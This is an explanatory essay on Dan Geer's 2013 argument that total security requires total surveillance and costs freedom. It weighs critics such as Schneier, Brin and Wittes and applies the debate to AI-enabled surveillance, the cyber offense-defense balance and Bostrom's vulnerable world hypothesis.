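# Dan Geer on security and freedom, and what his argument means for AI surveillance and AI oversight

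## What Geer argued in 2013

Daniel E. Geer Jr. is an American computer security analyst who has worked since the 1980s on protecting computer networks and measuring their risks. In October 2013 he gave a talk, "Tradeoffs in Cyber Security", about what it would take to protect a society against every possible attack. He said it would take total surveillance, meaning a record of everything that happens in a system, so complete that anything missing from it cannot have happened. He argued that a society that defends itself this way stops being free. His argument has more steps than the simple trade people usually shorten it to, in which each gain in security through central control takes away some freedom or privacy. Some of its steps are much stronger than others. The same trade is now in dispute over AI, as governments and companies use AI to watch people and governments consider watching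 the chips and companies behind the most capable AI.

Geer studied electrical engineering and computer science at MIT and earned a doctorate in biostatistics at Harvard. At MIT he managed technical development for Project Athena, a campus-wide computing system whose staff built Kerberos, a widely used protocol for proving identity on an untrusted network. OWASP, a software security foundation, lists among his later milestones the first information security consulting firm on Wall Street (1992) and the 2003 paper "Cyberinsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly". By 2013 he was chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, a CIA-linked firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

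Geer gave the talk as the keynote of a cybersecurity symposium at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Bogstad (2013), in *Dan Geer on privacy vs. security in the modern age*, recommended it to a computing mailing list as "amazing". Four months before the talk, newspapers had begun to publish documents that the contractor Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency (NSA), which showed that the agency was collecting phone and internet records in bulk. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Dan Geer Explains the Government Surveillance Mentality*, presented the talk as an explanation of why the NSA wanted to collect everything.

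### Proving that something did not happen

Geer's starting example was software sold by a data protection company he had worked for. It monitored every system call on a customer's machine. A system call is the request a program makes when it needs the operating system to open a file, write to a disk or send something over a network. Data could not move without one, so the software caught every movement. Geer did not name the company, but it was very probably Verdasys, because the security firm Fortra notes on its blog that he was chief scientist there and welcomes his description of the product.

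Such software could show a company that a certain file never left the building. If the file is missing from a list of every data movement, it did not leave, but if the list covers only some movements, the file may have left by a route that nobody recorded. Only a complete record, in Geer's phrasing, lets anyone treat the absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The alternative is to ask narrower questions, such as whether a user can copy data to a USB stick or whether an outgoing email contains a Social Security number. Companies usually come up with these questions after a loss. They disable or put a barrier around whatever feature the thief used, then wait for the next loss.

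This logic is correct, but it concerns proof, and most decisions need only good odds. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone stole a file last month, and the company's sensors catch nine thefts in ten and never raise a false alarm. If the sensors detect nothing, the chance of a theft falls to about 1 percent. The manager has learned a great deal from an incomplete record, but can't use it to rule out theft. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that no monitoring software stops a person from copying a screen onto paper with a pen. Even a complete record of a machine can miss what happens in the room, so anyone who wants certainty about the room has to record the room too.

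Geer then turns from companies to governments. A president who responds to an attack by saying "Never again" promises that a whole class of events will not happen, and whoever has to keep that promise must prove many negatives. "Proving a negative requires omniscience", Geer said, and omniscience requires "god-like powers". On this account, agencies that gather everything are responding rationally to an order that nobody could carry out any other way. Another of Schneier's readers quoted a passage in which Geer traces the responsibility back to voters, who he said rarely ask legislatures to make mitigation effective and keep asking them "to make failure impossible". Geer objects to that goal. An agency told to limit the damage from attacks would need far less data than one told to ensure that no attack ever occurs.

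### Why the defender falls behind

Geer's third step was to argue that guarding against each known method of attack, which a government might try as an alternative to total surveillance, becomes unaffordable. An attacker pays once to find a new method, but the defender has to keep paying to guard against every method found so far.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new attack costs 100 to find and each known attack costs 5 a year to guard against. After *n* attacks the defender spends 5*n* a year, so from the twenty-first attack on, the defender spends more each year guarding against known attacks than the attacker spends finding a new one. The defender's total spending also overtakes the attacker's, but later, because it grows with the square of time while the attacker's grows linearly. With one new attack a year, the attacker has spent 100*n* after *n* years and the defender 5*n*(*n*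 + 1)/2, and the totals are equal in year 39. Geer said that once the two cost curves cross, the attacker never again has to worry about whether an attack will pay, and he believed that they had crossed "some time ago".

Geer's argument depends heavily on the assumption that old attacks never stop working. If systems change fast enough that each attack stops working after fifteen years, upkeep in the example levels off at 75 and the curves never meet. A single redesign that blocks a whole family of attacks has a similar effect, as does anything that makes new attacks harder to find. The argument therefore describes a tendency in systems that add new parts on top of old ones, which fairly describes most computing in 2013, but it does not establish that defenders must lose everywhere.

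In the fourth step, the defender lists what is good and blocks everything else, instead of listing what is bad. Geer compared this to application whitelisting, in which a computer runs only the programs on an approved list. Given the cost curves, this helps the defender because an approved list grows with the number of things people legitimately want to do, not with the number of attacks. The drawback is for people who write harmless new programs, which will not run until somebody approves them. Geer called the approach "an offensive strategy used for defensive purposes". He later acknowledged that it can fail, because some malware can add new functions to a program after the computer has checked and started it.

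Geer treated whitelisting and total surveillance here as two forms of the same rule, but they differ. A company can log everything its staff do without blocking any of it, or block nearly everything without keeping a log. Complete recording makes any rule easier to enforce, and it may well make people cautious, but it does not by itself forbid anything. So even if the first three steps are all sound, a defender could still choose between watching and forbidding.

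### From the computer to the society

In the last step of his argument, Geer calls a society free if people may do anything the rules do not forbid, and unfree if they may do only what the rules expressly allow. He said that the United States began as a free society in this sense, and that the weight of regulation can only push it toward being unfree. He argued that when defenders respond to attackers' permanent advantage by forbidding whatever they have not approved, they encourage a computing environment without the freedom Americans are used to. The science fiction writer David Brin quoted the passage on free and unfree societies at length on his blog and thought it full of insight.

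That conclusion is about a computing environment. An employer who locks down office laptops doesn't change the law, and employees can still do as they like at home. Extending the conclusion to society requires the further premise that people come to live so much of their lives through computers that the rules of the machine become the rules they live under. Geer plainly believed this and has argued for it at length elsewhere. The claim that regulation can only reduce freedom is harder to accept, because a law against opening other people's letters forbids something and still makes most people freer.

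In Geer's account, much of the pressure for more surveillance comes from citizens, and none of this requires a government that wants power for its own sake. Whenever people ask the government for something that depends on more data, they are also asking it to collect that data, whether or not they think of it that way. Geer asked his audience how they felt about detecting traffic jams from how quickly drivers' phones pass from one cell tower to the next, and about pricing car insurance from a daily readout of the car's black box. He also asked about having Google and Bing report searches for cold remedies to the health authorities, and about a power grid that cuts the bill but reports, minute by minute, what is switched on in the house. All of these are useful, and a reasonable person could agree to each one.

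Falling prices have the same effect. Geer estimated that computing power per dollar was growing a hundredfold each decade, storage a thousandfold and bandwidth ten-thousandfold. At those rates, a full store of data becomes a thousand times larger in ten years but takes a tenth as long to send elsewhere, so he could say that data becomes more mobile even as it accumulates. Keeping everything had also become cheaper than choosing what to delete. The blogger Jesse Warden, in *Trade Offs in Cyber Security by Dan Geer*, highlighted Geer's comparison with the financial crisis. Geer argued that putting too much of one's data into an institution too big to influence is as foolish as putting too much money into one too big to fail.

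### What he recommended

Geer said that preventing terrorism well is better than preventing it perfectly, and that holding this view is not anti-government. He added that it is not heartless to notice that if every life is literally priceless, there will never be enough money. His preference follows from the earlier steps of his argument, because measures that leave some gaps provide most of the protection, and trying to close the last gap requires omniscience. Some of his first readers nevertheless took him for an advocate of total surveillance because he explained the reasoning behind it so well. Several commenters on Schneier's post read the talk as an intelligence insider's defense of it, and one urged the others to keep Geer's employer in mind.

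Geer said less about what to do. Brin complained that a brilliant diagnosis led to no solution, and Warden, who admired the talk, could not find one either. This is a little unfair, since Warden's own excerpts include a concrete proposal to make internet providers choose between two regimes. They could inspect the traffic they carry, charge by its content and be responsible for anything illegal in it, or they could carry everything without inspecting it and receive legal protection for doing so. Geer also announced that he was opting out of many corporate data collection schemes, while conceding that he could do so because he was old enough and had made his money. He did not say how much failure a society should tolerate or who should decide. He mentioned Brin's idea of letting citizens watch the watchers, along with Schneier's objection to it, but did not choose between them.

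### Before and after the talk

Geer's 2013 argument grew out of things he had been saying for years. Schneier (2008), in *Dan Geer on Security, Monoculture, Metrics, Evolution, Etc*, quoted Geer's speech at that year's Source Boston conference. Geer asked how much security people really want, and answered that "a world without failure is a world without freedom". He added that in a world where crime is impossible, nobody can prove that they are not a criminal.

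He repeated those lines in a 2010 essay for the *Harvard National Security Journal*, where he also adapted the engineers' saying "Fast, Cheap, Reliable: Choose Two" to public policy as "Freedom, Security, Convenience: Choose Two". Summaries of his views usually leave out convenience. If freedom and security were the only two goods, every gain in security would have to come out of freedom. With three, people can keep both freedom and security if they accept inconvenience, for instance by looking after their own machines instead of having a provider inspect their traffic. Geer ranked freedom first, security second and convenience last, but he expected most people to choose otherwise. The public had happily accepted phone location tracking so that callers to 911 need not know where they were, and he concluded that the price of security, if anyone accepted it, would be "paid in the coin of privacy".

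In the same essay, Geer supported some role for government. He wrote that national policy should aim to absorb risk rather than avoid it, which means being able to keep working while parts of the system are down or in enemy hands. He expected that solving the problems would require central help, though the solution itself would not be central. He also claimed that nobody can vouch for a product's supply chain without a surveillance state, a point that comes up again in the dispute over AI chips.

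After Charlotte, Geer also spoke to the agencies he was describing. In *Three Speeches on Cybersecurity by Dan Geer*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (2014) listed talks at the NSA, at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, and at the RSA conference, a large industry gathering. The RSA speech, *We Are All Intelligence Officers Now* (Geer, 2014), reused much of the 2013 material and supplied the premise missing from the last step. Geer traced the demand for surveillance to dependence. The American food supply chain, for example, holds less than a week's stock and runs on digital services from the tractor to the warehouse. As the parts of a society depend more on each other, it can fail in more ways, and its protectors must rely more on predictions from data gathered broadly rather than on particular suspects.

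In the same speech he first said that government and private collection differ only in consent, then corrected himself and added that a company stops collecting when more data no longer brings in money, whereas a government stops only when it runs out of storage, which kept getting cheaper. He was more pessimistic about individuals' privacy than he had been the year before. A person who never uploads a photograph still appears in other people's, so opting out works less well as more people opt in. His working definition of privacy had become "the effective capacity to misrepresent yourself".

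Geer (2014) added a constitutional worry in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, his August keynote at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. A legislature controls the executive mainly through money. If surveillance becomes too cheap to meter, the executive no longer needs to ask for funds, and the legislature loses that control. Yet in the same address he called for a law that would force organizations to report serious cybersecurity failures to a central body, as doctors must report certain infectious diseases. Reporting of smaller failures would be voluntary and anonymized. Such a law would leave conduct permitted by default and require an account only when something has gone badly wrong.

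His later remarks on AI are more about who owns it and whether anyone can test it than about whom it watches. In *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) warned of "data feudalism". They argued that a language model's behavior depends more on its training data than on its code, and that a few companies that gathered data from the open internet early were now restricting access to what they held. Everyone else builds on those companies' models without being able to see what went into them. These companies are another example of the institution too big to influence, and they already hold the public's data.

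Teresa Shea, a former head of signals intelligence at the NSA, interviewed Geer around the end of 2024 for The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*. He still thought attackers had the structural advantage, but he saw machine learning as a "natural experiment" that might settle the old question of whether software flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, defenders who find and fix them faster than programmers add new ones will eventually make progress, and the defender's costs he described in 2013 will stop growing. If they are dense, searching for them is a waste of money. Until someone knows which is true, he said, it is prudent to make recovery nearly instant, so that a successful attack hardly matters.

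Generative AI troubled him for a different reason. Unlike ordinary software, it does not always give the same output for the same input, which makes it hard to debug. He doubted that any test short of public release could show how such a system would behave at world scale, though he admired the staged trials required of drug makers and thought he might write about a digital equivalent. He also wondered whether each AI would need a second AI to watch it, and whether that would use half as much electricity again, twice as much, or ten times as much.

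## Does more security have to cost freedom?

People who shorten Geer's argument to "more security means less freedom" could mean three things. They could mean that every security measure reduces freedom, or that only measures that depend on knowing everything do. Or they could mean that a society can become more secure without losing freedom until it runs out of easy improvements, and after that it has to give up some freedom. Geer came closest to the claim about knowing everything. The claim about easy improvements is the most useful for policy, because it helps a government decide what to try first. The claim that every measure reduces freedom is false, as a few ordinary examples show.

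### Protection without watching

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. A woman who encrypts her laptop is safer from thieves without anyone having to learn anything about her. Encryption also hinders the police when a laptop belongs to a suspect, which reduces one kind of security but doesn't reduce the woman's freedom.

Memory-safe programming languages automatically block most mistakes in which a program reads or writes a part of the computer's memory that it should not touch. These mistakes cause many serious flaws, so blocking them keeps part of the defender's costs from growing. Some of these languages forbid code by default, rejecting any that the automatic checks cannot show to be safe. This restricts what programmers can write, but people who use the finished program can still do everything they did before. The main drawback is the time and money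 it takes to rewrite old software.

Schneier had made the general argument five years before Geer's talk, in *Security vs. Privacy* (January 2008). He was attacking a plan by US intelligence officials to monitor all internet communications. A man working on the plan had told *The New Yorker* that people in his business considered privacy and security "a zero-sum game". Schneier offered door locks, burglar alarms and tall fences as counterexamples. He thought airline security had improved since 2001 because of stronger cockpit doors, passengers who knew they had to fight back, and possibly armed marshals. He dismissed every airline measure that reduced privacy as security theater. In his view, security affects privacy only when it relies on identity, and the real conflict is between liberty and control.

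His rule about identity is too strong, since a guard who searches every bag learns private things without learning any names. Geer could also answer that security without identity is becoming rare. In a passage of the 2013 talk that Warden quoted, he predicted that sensors would observe people's identities instead of people asserting them. A camera that counts passengers in a station does not identify anyone until somebody adds face recognition, which may take only a software update.

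Geer would also answer that a lock cannot prove that nobody came in. That matters to a president who has promised "Never again", but not to a householder who just wants fewer burglaries. Geer did not want perfect prevention either, so he and Schneier hardly disagree about locks. A critic on the blog flyingpenguin, in *Dan Geer on "Cybersecurity and National Policy"*, went further and offered the car and the mobile phone as technologies that combine freedom, security and convenience. The phone is a poor choice, because Geer used its location tracking as one of his main examples of people giving up privacy for convenience.

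### When the easy improvements run out

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule drew the standard picture of a trade-off that begins only at a certain point in *Terror in the Balance*, their 2007 book about emergency powers. As Blackman (2011) described it in *The Social Cost Frontier*, their figure has liberty on one axis and security on the other, with a curve between them like the guns-and-butter curve taught in economics. At any point on this curve, which they call the security-liberty frontier, every available policy that would give more of one good would give less of the other. Vermeule (2014) stressed in *Security and Liberty* that a government below the frontier can increase both.

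A company with unencrypted laptops, shared passwords and software that is years out of date can fix all three, and its staff lose only a little convenience. After that, the main remaining danger may be an employee with legitimate access who decides to sell the customer list. To catch that employee, the company has to watch what its staff do with files. It has now reached the frontier, where each further cut in the risk requires closer watching. New protective technology can move the frontier outward, and new kinds of attack can move it back in.

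Total surveillance is at the far end of the curve, where security is as close to perfect as anyone can make it and little freedom remains. Geer gave good reasons to think the curve ends there. But we can infer little from that endpoint about the slope in the middle, where a society might get a lot of security for a small loss of freedom, and nothing about how far below the curve a society is now.

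Vermeule argued that critics who point to policies below the frontier are agreeing with him without realizing it. In *Against a Crude Balance*, Wittes (2011), a legal writer at the Brookings Institution, accepted the logic but called it "obvious to the point of meaninglessness", since any two goods conflict at some point. He thought the frontier was worth drawing only if real policy lies close to it. Posner and Vermeule believed it does. In extracts from their book in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they argued that a rational, well-functioning government is already on the frontier when an emergency strikes. They reasoned, in a passage Wittes quoted, that only a very dysfunctional government would turn down measures that supporters of security and supporters of freedom both want.

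That may be plausible for airports, but it is hard to believe about software. Companies, not governments, choose most of the measures that make software safe, and when they choose badly, their customers bear much of the loss. In his 2014 Black Hat address, Geer said that religion and software were the only two products exempt from product liability. He and Poul-Henning Kamp proposed giving software makers a choice. A maker that handed over its complete source code and let customers disable any part they distrusted would owe no more than a refund if something went wrong. A maker that refused would have to pay for whatever damage its product did in normal use.

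This rule would not require any surveillance. Companies would lose the freedom to sell careless work without consequences, but their customers would be safer and would sometimes have more control over their own machines. If such a gain was still available in 2014, after decades of commercial software, then computing was far below the frontier, where more security requires giving up freedom.

### Whose freedom, and whose security

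Wittes also objected to the image of a balance, in which one side can rise only if the other falls. He argued that liberty and security usually depend on each other, and he took the phrase "hostile symbiosis" from a 1929 biology treatise to describe partners that need each other but can also harm each other. He thought his view was supported by Benjamin Franklin's line about people who give up essential liberty for a little temporary safety, though the other side often quotes it, as Schneier did in his 2008 essay. Franklin wrote it in 1755, when the Pennsylvania Assembly wanted to tax the Penn family's lands to pay for defense of the frontier. The liberty he meant was the Assembly's right to govern, which it wanted to use to buy security.

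As evidence, Wittes compared the countries that Freedom House rates as most free, such as New Zealand and the Scandinavian states, with those it rates as least free, such as North Korea and Somalia, and asked where a reader would feel safer. The comparison refutes the claim that unfree countries are generally safe. But wealth and honest courts could easily produce both freedom and security, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any particular measure, such as whether another thousand cameras would make New Zealand freer.

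His question about whose liberty and whose security are at stake is more useful. When the police patrol a playground that drug dealers had taken over, the children become safer and freer, while the dealers become less safe and less free. Cases are harder when the police do not know who is guilty, because innocent suspects then lose some freedom for other people's protection. Wittes also borrowed a point about baselines from the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt. The British had fewer rights in 1940 than in 1936, but Bobbitt compared their position in 1940 with what it would have been if their government had given Hitler a free hand. Geer's remark that regulation can only make a society less free leaves out that comparison.

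Wittes concluded that "the proper amount of surveillance to maximize freedom is not zero". He meant surveillance of platforms, his term for places and services open to the public, such as playgrounds, airports, the mail and the internet. He thought people accept such surveillance when it targets nobody in particular, aims to deter harm rather than build a criminal case, treats everyone alike, and intrudes no more than the threat justifies. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US Postal Service began to scan mail for spores, and Wittes thought scanning internet traffic for malicious code was much the same.

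Geer has a strong answer to this, which is that a sensor on a network can keep what it picks up, while a police officer on a playground forgets almost everyone who walks past. Geer also expected the cost of keeping those records to go on falling. Records collected without a target can later be used to target anyone. At Black Hat he wondered whether ever more sensors were "destroying our safety in order to save it". Wittes did want safeguards against abuse, and he could reply that a good scanner keeps only the malicious code. But a scanner like that does not produce the complete record needed to prove a negative. Wittes's best examples of surveillance that makes people freer all depend on the surveillance being incomplete.

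### Watching the watchers

Brin's proposal, reciprocal transparency, assumes that the powerful will watch everyone else whatever the law says. He argued in his 1990s book *The Transparent Society* that the watched should therefore be able to watch them back. His 2008 essay *In Defense of a Transparent Society* compares this to a restaurant. Diners in an open room rarely stare at other tables, because others would see them staring. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, the room would seem more private, but people could listen at the screens without anyone noticing.

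In 2013 Brin complained that Geer had mentioned this idea and then dropped it. He thought Geer had accepted a paternalistic model, in which one protector keeps everyone safe, and had overlooked the resilience of a society with many independent centers of power. Informed citizens and competing institutions can notice and repair each other's failures, while the failure of a single protector leaves everyone exposed.

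Schneier made his objection in *Privacy and Power* in March 2008. He imagined a police officer who stops someone and asks for identification. With a name, the officer can search databases, open a police record or add the person to a watch list. The person learns the officer's name in return but can do very little with it. Schneier suggested thinking of existing power as the exponent in an equation that gives the value of new information. When Geer retold this in his talk, he made the new information the exponent instead.

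If information simply adds to power, equal disclosure reduces an agency's relative advantage over a citizen. If the relationship is exponential, as in both Geer's and Schneier's versions, equal disclosure increases that advantage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the citizen has 2 units of power and the agency has 10. With addition, if each learns something worth 3 units, they end up with 5 and 13, so the agency goes from five times as powerful as the citizen to 2.6 times. In Geer's version, raising the exponent from 1 to 2 turns 2 and 10 into 4 and 100, so the agency becomes twenty-five times as powerful. In Schneier's version, 2 units of information are worth 2², or 4, to the citizen and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to the agency.

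Brin replied that Schneier had "never once backed-up" the exponent with research, which is fair, since Schneier offered examples and no measurements. Brin's more interesting reply was that citizens can pool their power by joining organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which hire lawyers and engineers that no member could afford alone. In the example, five citizens who pool their power have 10 units, the same as the agency, so equal disclosure favors neither side under any of the formulas. Brin also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, prizes for people who expose their bosses' schemes, and rival elites who have reasons to expose each other. He did not measure any of this either, and both men relied mostly on anecdotes to answer the empirical question of whether organized citizens can keep up with an agency.

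Schneier's best anecdote partly supports Brin. Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old arrested over a shooting in New York, secretly recorded his questioning on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that the questioning had happened. After the defense produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective later faced perjury charges. Schneier and Brin both want citizens to be able to record the police. They disagree about citizens' privacy. Schneier thinks that forcing openness on ordinary people makes them weaker, while Brin doubts that any elite will ever agree to stop watching people.

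But Crespo also needed a court that would hear his recording and prosecutors who had to respond to it. Geer's best answer to Brin is that people can see clearly into an institution that is too big for them to change. Geer's worry about surveillance too cheap to need a budget also applies here, because a legislature's control of money is one of the main ways organized citizens can act on what they learn. Still, Brin was wrong that Geer had no form of reciprocal transparency to offer. Geer's liability proposal of the following year would have applied it to software by rewarding makers for letting customers inspect what runs on their machines.

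### Do attackers keep their advantage?

Geer thought locks would not be enough because he believed attackers have a lasting advantage. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Georgetown University researcher Lohn collected the published arguments on this question and found nine for each side. Attackers choose their target, timing and goal, and they need to succeed only once. Defenders have to keep everything running and usually have more bureaucracy to get through. But defenders build the systems that attackers have to operate in, and they can observe almost anything on their own networks, though usually not everything at once. An attacker also has to get past every layer of protection. Lohn found that scholars lean toward the view that attackers have the advantage, but have reached no consensus.

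Geer believed that the two cost curves had crossed before 2013. But Lohn, citing earlier work, noted that estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. Some of that spread must come from differences between operations, but it is too wide for anyone to say with much confidence where the attacker's curve is.

Lohn expected AI to strengthen some arguments on each side and weaken others, and reached no overall verdict. The cost curves give a more definite answer, at least about what to look for. The defender's yearly bill exceeds the price of a new attack once the number of known attacks passes *F*/*u*, where *F* is the cost of finding an attack and *u* is the yearly cost of guarding against one. In the earlier example, this threshold was 100/5, or 20. If AI makes finding attacks ten times cheaper and changes nothing else, the threshold drops to 2. If it also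 makes guarding ten times cheaper, the threshold returns to 20, although attackers will reach it sooner because they find attacks faster. Repair has a much larger effect. If defenders use the same AI to find flaws and permanently remove nine in ten of them, only a tenth of the attacks need guarding against, and the threshold rises to 200.

By late 2026, AI systems were finding serious flaws in widely used software, and they could help people exploit those flaws as well as repair them. Attackers benefit at once when flaws become easier to find, but a repair helps only after someone has tested and installed it. AI therefore probably lowers the attacker's curve before the defender's, and lowers the defender's only for systems that somebody maintains. For example, a hospital that depends on a machine whose maker has gone out of business gets most of the harm and little of the benefit.

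Defenders' prospects look better over the longer term. Lohn pointed out that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organizations could set up their defenses as well as the largest companies do, and might be harder to attack because they have less to expose. Defenders could also eventually find and fix all the flaws in their systems, or move to designs they can prove secure. Either would undermine the common view that the best attackers can always get in, given enough time, because that view assumes there will always be new flaws to find. Whether defenders can run out of flaws to fix depends on whether flaws are sparse or dense, a question Geer raised and nobody has settled.

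Even if attackers keep their advantage, defenders can limit the damage from a successful attack. Lohn's examples include secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots, none of which requires surveillance. People may give up these safeguards because they are inconvenient, although convenience is the good that Geer ranked last. A car without a steering wheel can't be driven manually if its automation fails, and staff who leave a task to AI for years may forget how to do it.

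AI also makes the records themselves much more valuable to their owners. Defenders now throw away much of what their networks log because their staff could never read it all. AI can read far more of it and connect events that no single analyst would have seen together. It can still miss things, especially when an attacker sets out to deceive it, but it gives companies and governments a new reason to keep everything.

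## Using AI to watch people

Writers on AI surveillance, AI chips or the oversight of AI companies do not seem to cite Geer's talk, though many make similar arguments, which they apparently reached on their own. Geer himself cited the talk for his definition of privacy in *Where the Science is Taking Us in Cybersecurity* (2015), which also discusses AI. He thought defenders would inevitably hand their work to software, because people react too slowly to automated attacks. He expected this software to learn what is normal and treat everything else as suspicious, which would make it as likely to block dissidents hiding from a dictator as pedophiles hiding from the police.

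In November 2013, on the day Schneier posted an excerpt from the talk on his blog, a commenter called Christian connected it with AI. Christian objected to Geer's line that omniscience requires god-like powers. It would be enough, Christian wrote, to have a second person looking over each person's shoulder, and if AI could ever do that job as well as a human, someone would use it that way. Another commenter, Wael, replied that such a watcher still wouldn't know what anyone will do next year. Christian's watcher could prove that something had not happened, but it could not guarantee a president's promise of "Never again," which is about the future.

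### When software does the reading

In 2013 intelligence agencies could already store far more data than their staff could read. Watching one person around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs, so no country has enough people to watch everyone this way. AI-enabled surveillance, in which AI does the watching, searching or flagging that people used to do, is not limited by the number of people available to watch.

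Schneier (2023), in *AI and Mass Spying*, expected AI to change what governments and companies could learn about people. He distinguished surveillance, in which a private detective reports where someone went and whom they talked to, from spying, in which the detective bugs their home and reports what they said. Phones and credit cards had made surveillance cheap enough to do to everyone, but spying still needed people to listen until AI could do it.

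AI also reduces the work of building a surveillance system. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes operations that the company found and disrupted. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) highlighted the ones run by people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. In Mali, a single consultant working for the national security authorities had used Claude to create a system for collecting mobile phone data. These cases show that a government no longer needs a large technical staff to try to build such a system, but not how common such attempts are, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases.

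Software that can act on what it sees complicates Geer's distinction between free and unfree societies. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, Schneier and Penney (2026) expected systems that notice someone littering or jaywalking, add it to an official record and issue a fine immediately. A society with these systems would still permit anything its rules do not forbid. But people put up with many petty rules because the police rarely enforce them, and police who watch people with AI could easily enforce them all.

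Geer cared about proving that something did not happen, and AI helps less with that. Even a complete record can't provide this proof if the AI reading it sometimes misses things.

### If one failure is too many

Geer thought preventing terrorism well was better than preventing it perfectly. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a world in which that advice would fail because some future technology let small groups kill millions of people, as if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home. He argued that such a technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless governments became much better at stopping attacks in advance and at acting together across borders. As an illustration, he imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings, and human officers would look at whatever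 it flagged.

Some invented numbers show why Bostrom considered anything so extreme. Suppose 1,000 groups could each kill millions of people, and each has a 1 percent chance of trying in any given year, which makes about ten attempts a year. If the authorities stop 99 percent of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is still almost 10 percent a year, or 63 percent over a decade. "Never again" would be a reasonable demand in Bostrom's world, where the authorities would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts to bring the risk for the decade down to 1 percent.

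Bostrom left open whether we live in such a world. He offered the hypothesis as a new way to weigh the risks and benefits of near-universal surveillance, not as a recommendation for it, and he acknowledged that a tyrant could use the same system.

Leong (2020) made a shorter version of the argument in an online forum post, *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* Leong proposed a system that would look only for threats above a certain scale, perhaps with technology that kept people from seeing anything else, but doubted that it was worth trying to build support for the idea because many people would reject it by reflex.

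One respondent, who had taken a class on surveillance, predicted that governments would soon also want to use the system against ordinary terrorism. The respondent also expected people who felt watched to become less creative and less willing to take risks. The respondent preferred narrower record-keeping, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic biology equipment to log their transactions, as American gun dealers must. This would not work for cyberweapons, which anyone can write on an ordinary computer, so the respondent recommended better defenses against them. Leong agreed that mass surveillance would be terrifying but feared that its absence would be worse once one person could kill millions.

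Their disagreement depends largely on whether attacks will ever become that easy, and whether anything other than surveillance could stop them. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let an individual or small group do catastrophic damage. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) said that nobody knows of one today. He thought people would probably discover some eventually, and sooner with the help of AI far more capable than humans, though he based this on a scientist's intuition rather than a detailed argument. He also observed that the danger of a recipe depends on the setting. For example, a pathogen that would destroy one population may do little to another that is already immune. Vaccines and better defenses could therefore provide much of the protection that Bostrom's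 tags are meant to provide against such dangers. Nielsen worried most about recipes that no defense could stop, and for those he thought society might have to hold back the branches of science that lead to them.

### Finding 300 people among 300 million

A government that accepts Bostrom's premise still has to find the plotters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country of 300 million people contains 300 plotters, and that an AI detector reads everyone's records. It catches 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 297 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

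The detector is still useful, because it raises the chance that a given person is a plotter from one in a million to about one in a thousand for those it flags. But that is far too low to justify an arrest. If an investigator needed a week to check each flag, clearing the list would take 6,000 investigators about a year. For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one innocent person in a million, a thousandfold improvement.

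AI weakens this old objection to mass surveillance because it can also check the people who are flagged. If a second detector is just as accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, running it on the flagged people leaves 294 plotters and about 300 innocent people, a list investigators could manage. But two systems that read the same records will tend to make the same mistakes. Both may flag a novelist who researches poisons, for example. To make the second check independent, the government needs new information on 300,000 innocent people, such as their private messages or recordings from inside their homes.

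So more watching can bring more security, but only if someone can sort the true flags from the false ones, which requires closer watching. Collecting more data about everyone without making the detector more accurate mostly adds work. Six plotters also escape the two checks, which might be acceptable for ordinary terrorism but not in Bostrom's world. Geer warned in 2015 that fully automating security would make false alarms as harmful as they could be. When software blocks a bank account or sends the police on its own, a false alarm harms an innocent person before anyone has reviewed it.

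### From terrorism to loitering

The false-alarm problem gets worse when agencies use a system for less serious purposes than the one that justified it. Schneier and Cohn (2026) argued in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* that this happened after September 11, 2001. Fear that anyone could be the enemy led the US government to watch everyone, and methods it first defended as protection against terrorism became routine in policing and immigration enforcement. Much of the data now comes from companies. The FBI director told Congress that the bureau buys information about Americans from data brokers and intends to continue.

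Schneier and Cohn also complained that the national security agencies have never published a full account of the costs and benefits, or shown that mass surveillance stopped attacks they could not have stopped otherwise. Agencies keep some successes secret, so the lack of published evidence does not prove there were none. But they have had 25 years and a strong motive to present their best examples, and scrutiny has regularly discredited those examples.

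The history of the phone records program suggests that such powers can shrink as well as grow, though in this case it took about fourteen years and a leak. The government began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk soon after the 2001 attacks and officially confirmed it only after Snowden's disclosures in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court rejected the government's legal argument for the program, and Congress ended the indiscriminate collection.

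License plate cameras are a current example of how the uses of surveillance spread. Flock Safety runs a large network of them for American police departments. Its software reads plates and alerts officers to cars on a watch list. In his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2026) described how police arrested a writer who was driving a Range Rover from the manufacturer's press fleet. A dealer in Los Angeles had reported the theft of plates that read 34 03 DTM, with the 03 in small type, and the police entered them as 34 DTM. Flock's software missed the small digits on the writer's plate, 34 10 DTM, and reported a match. It was tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week.

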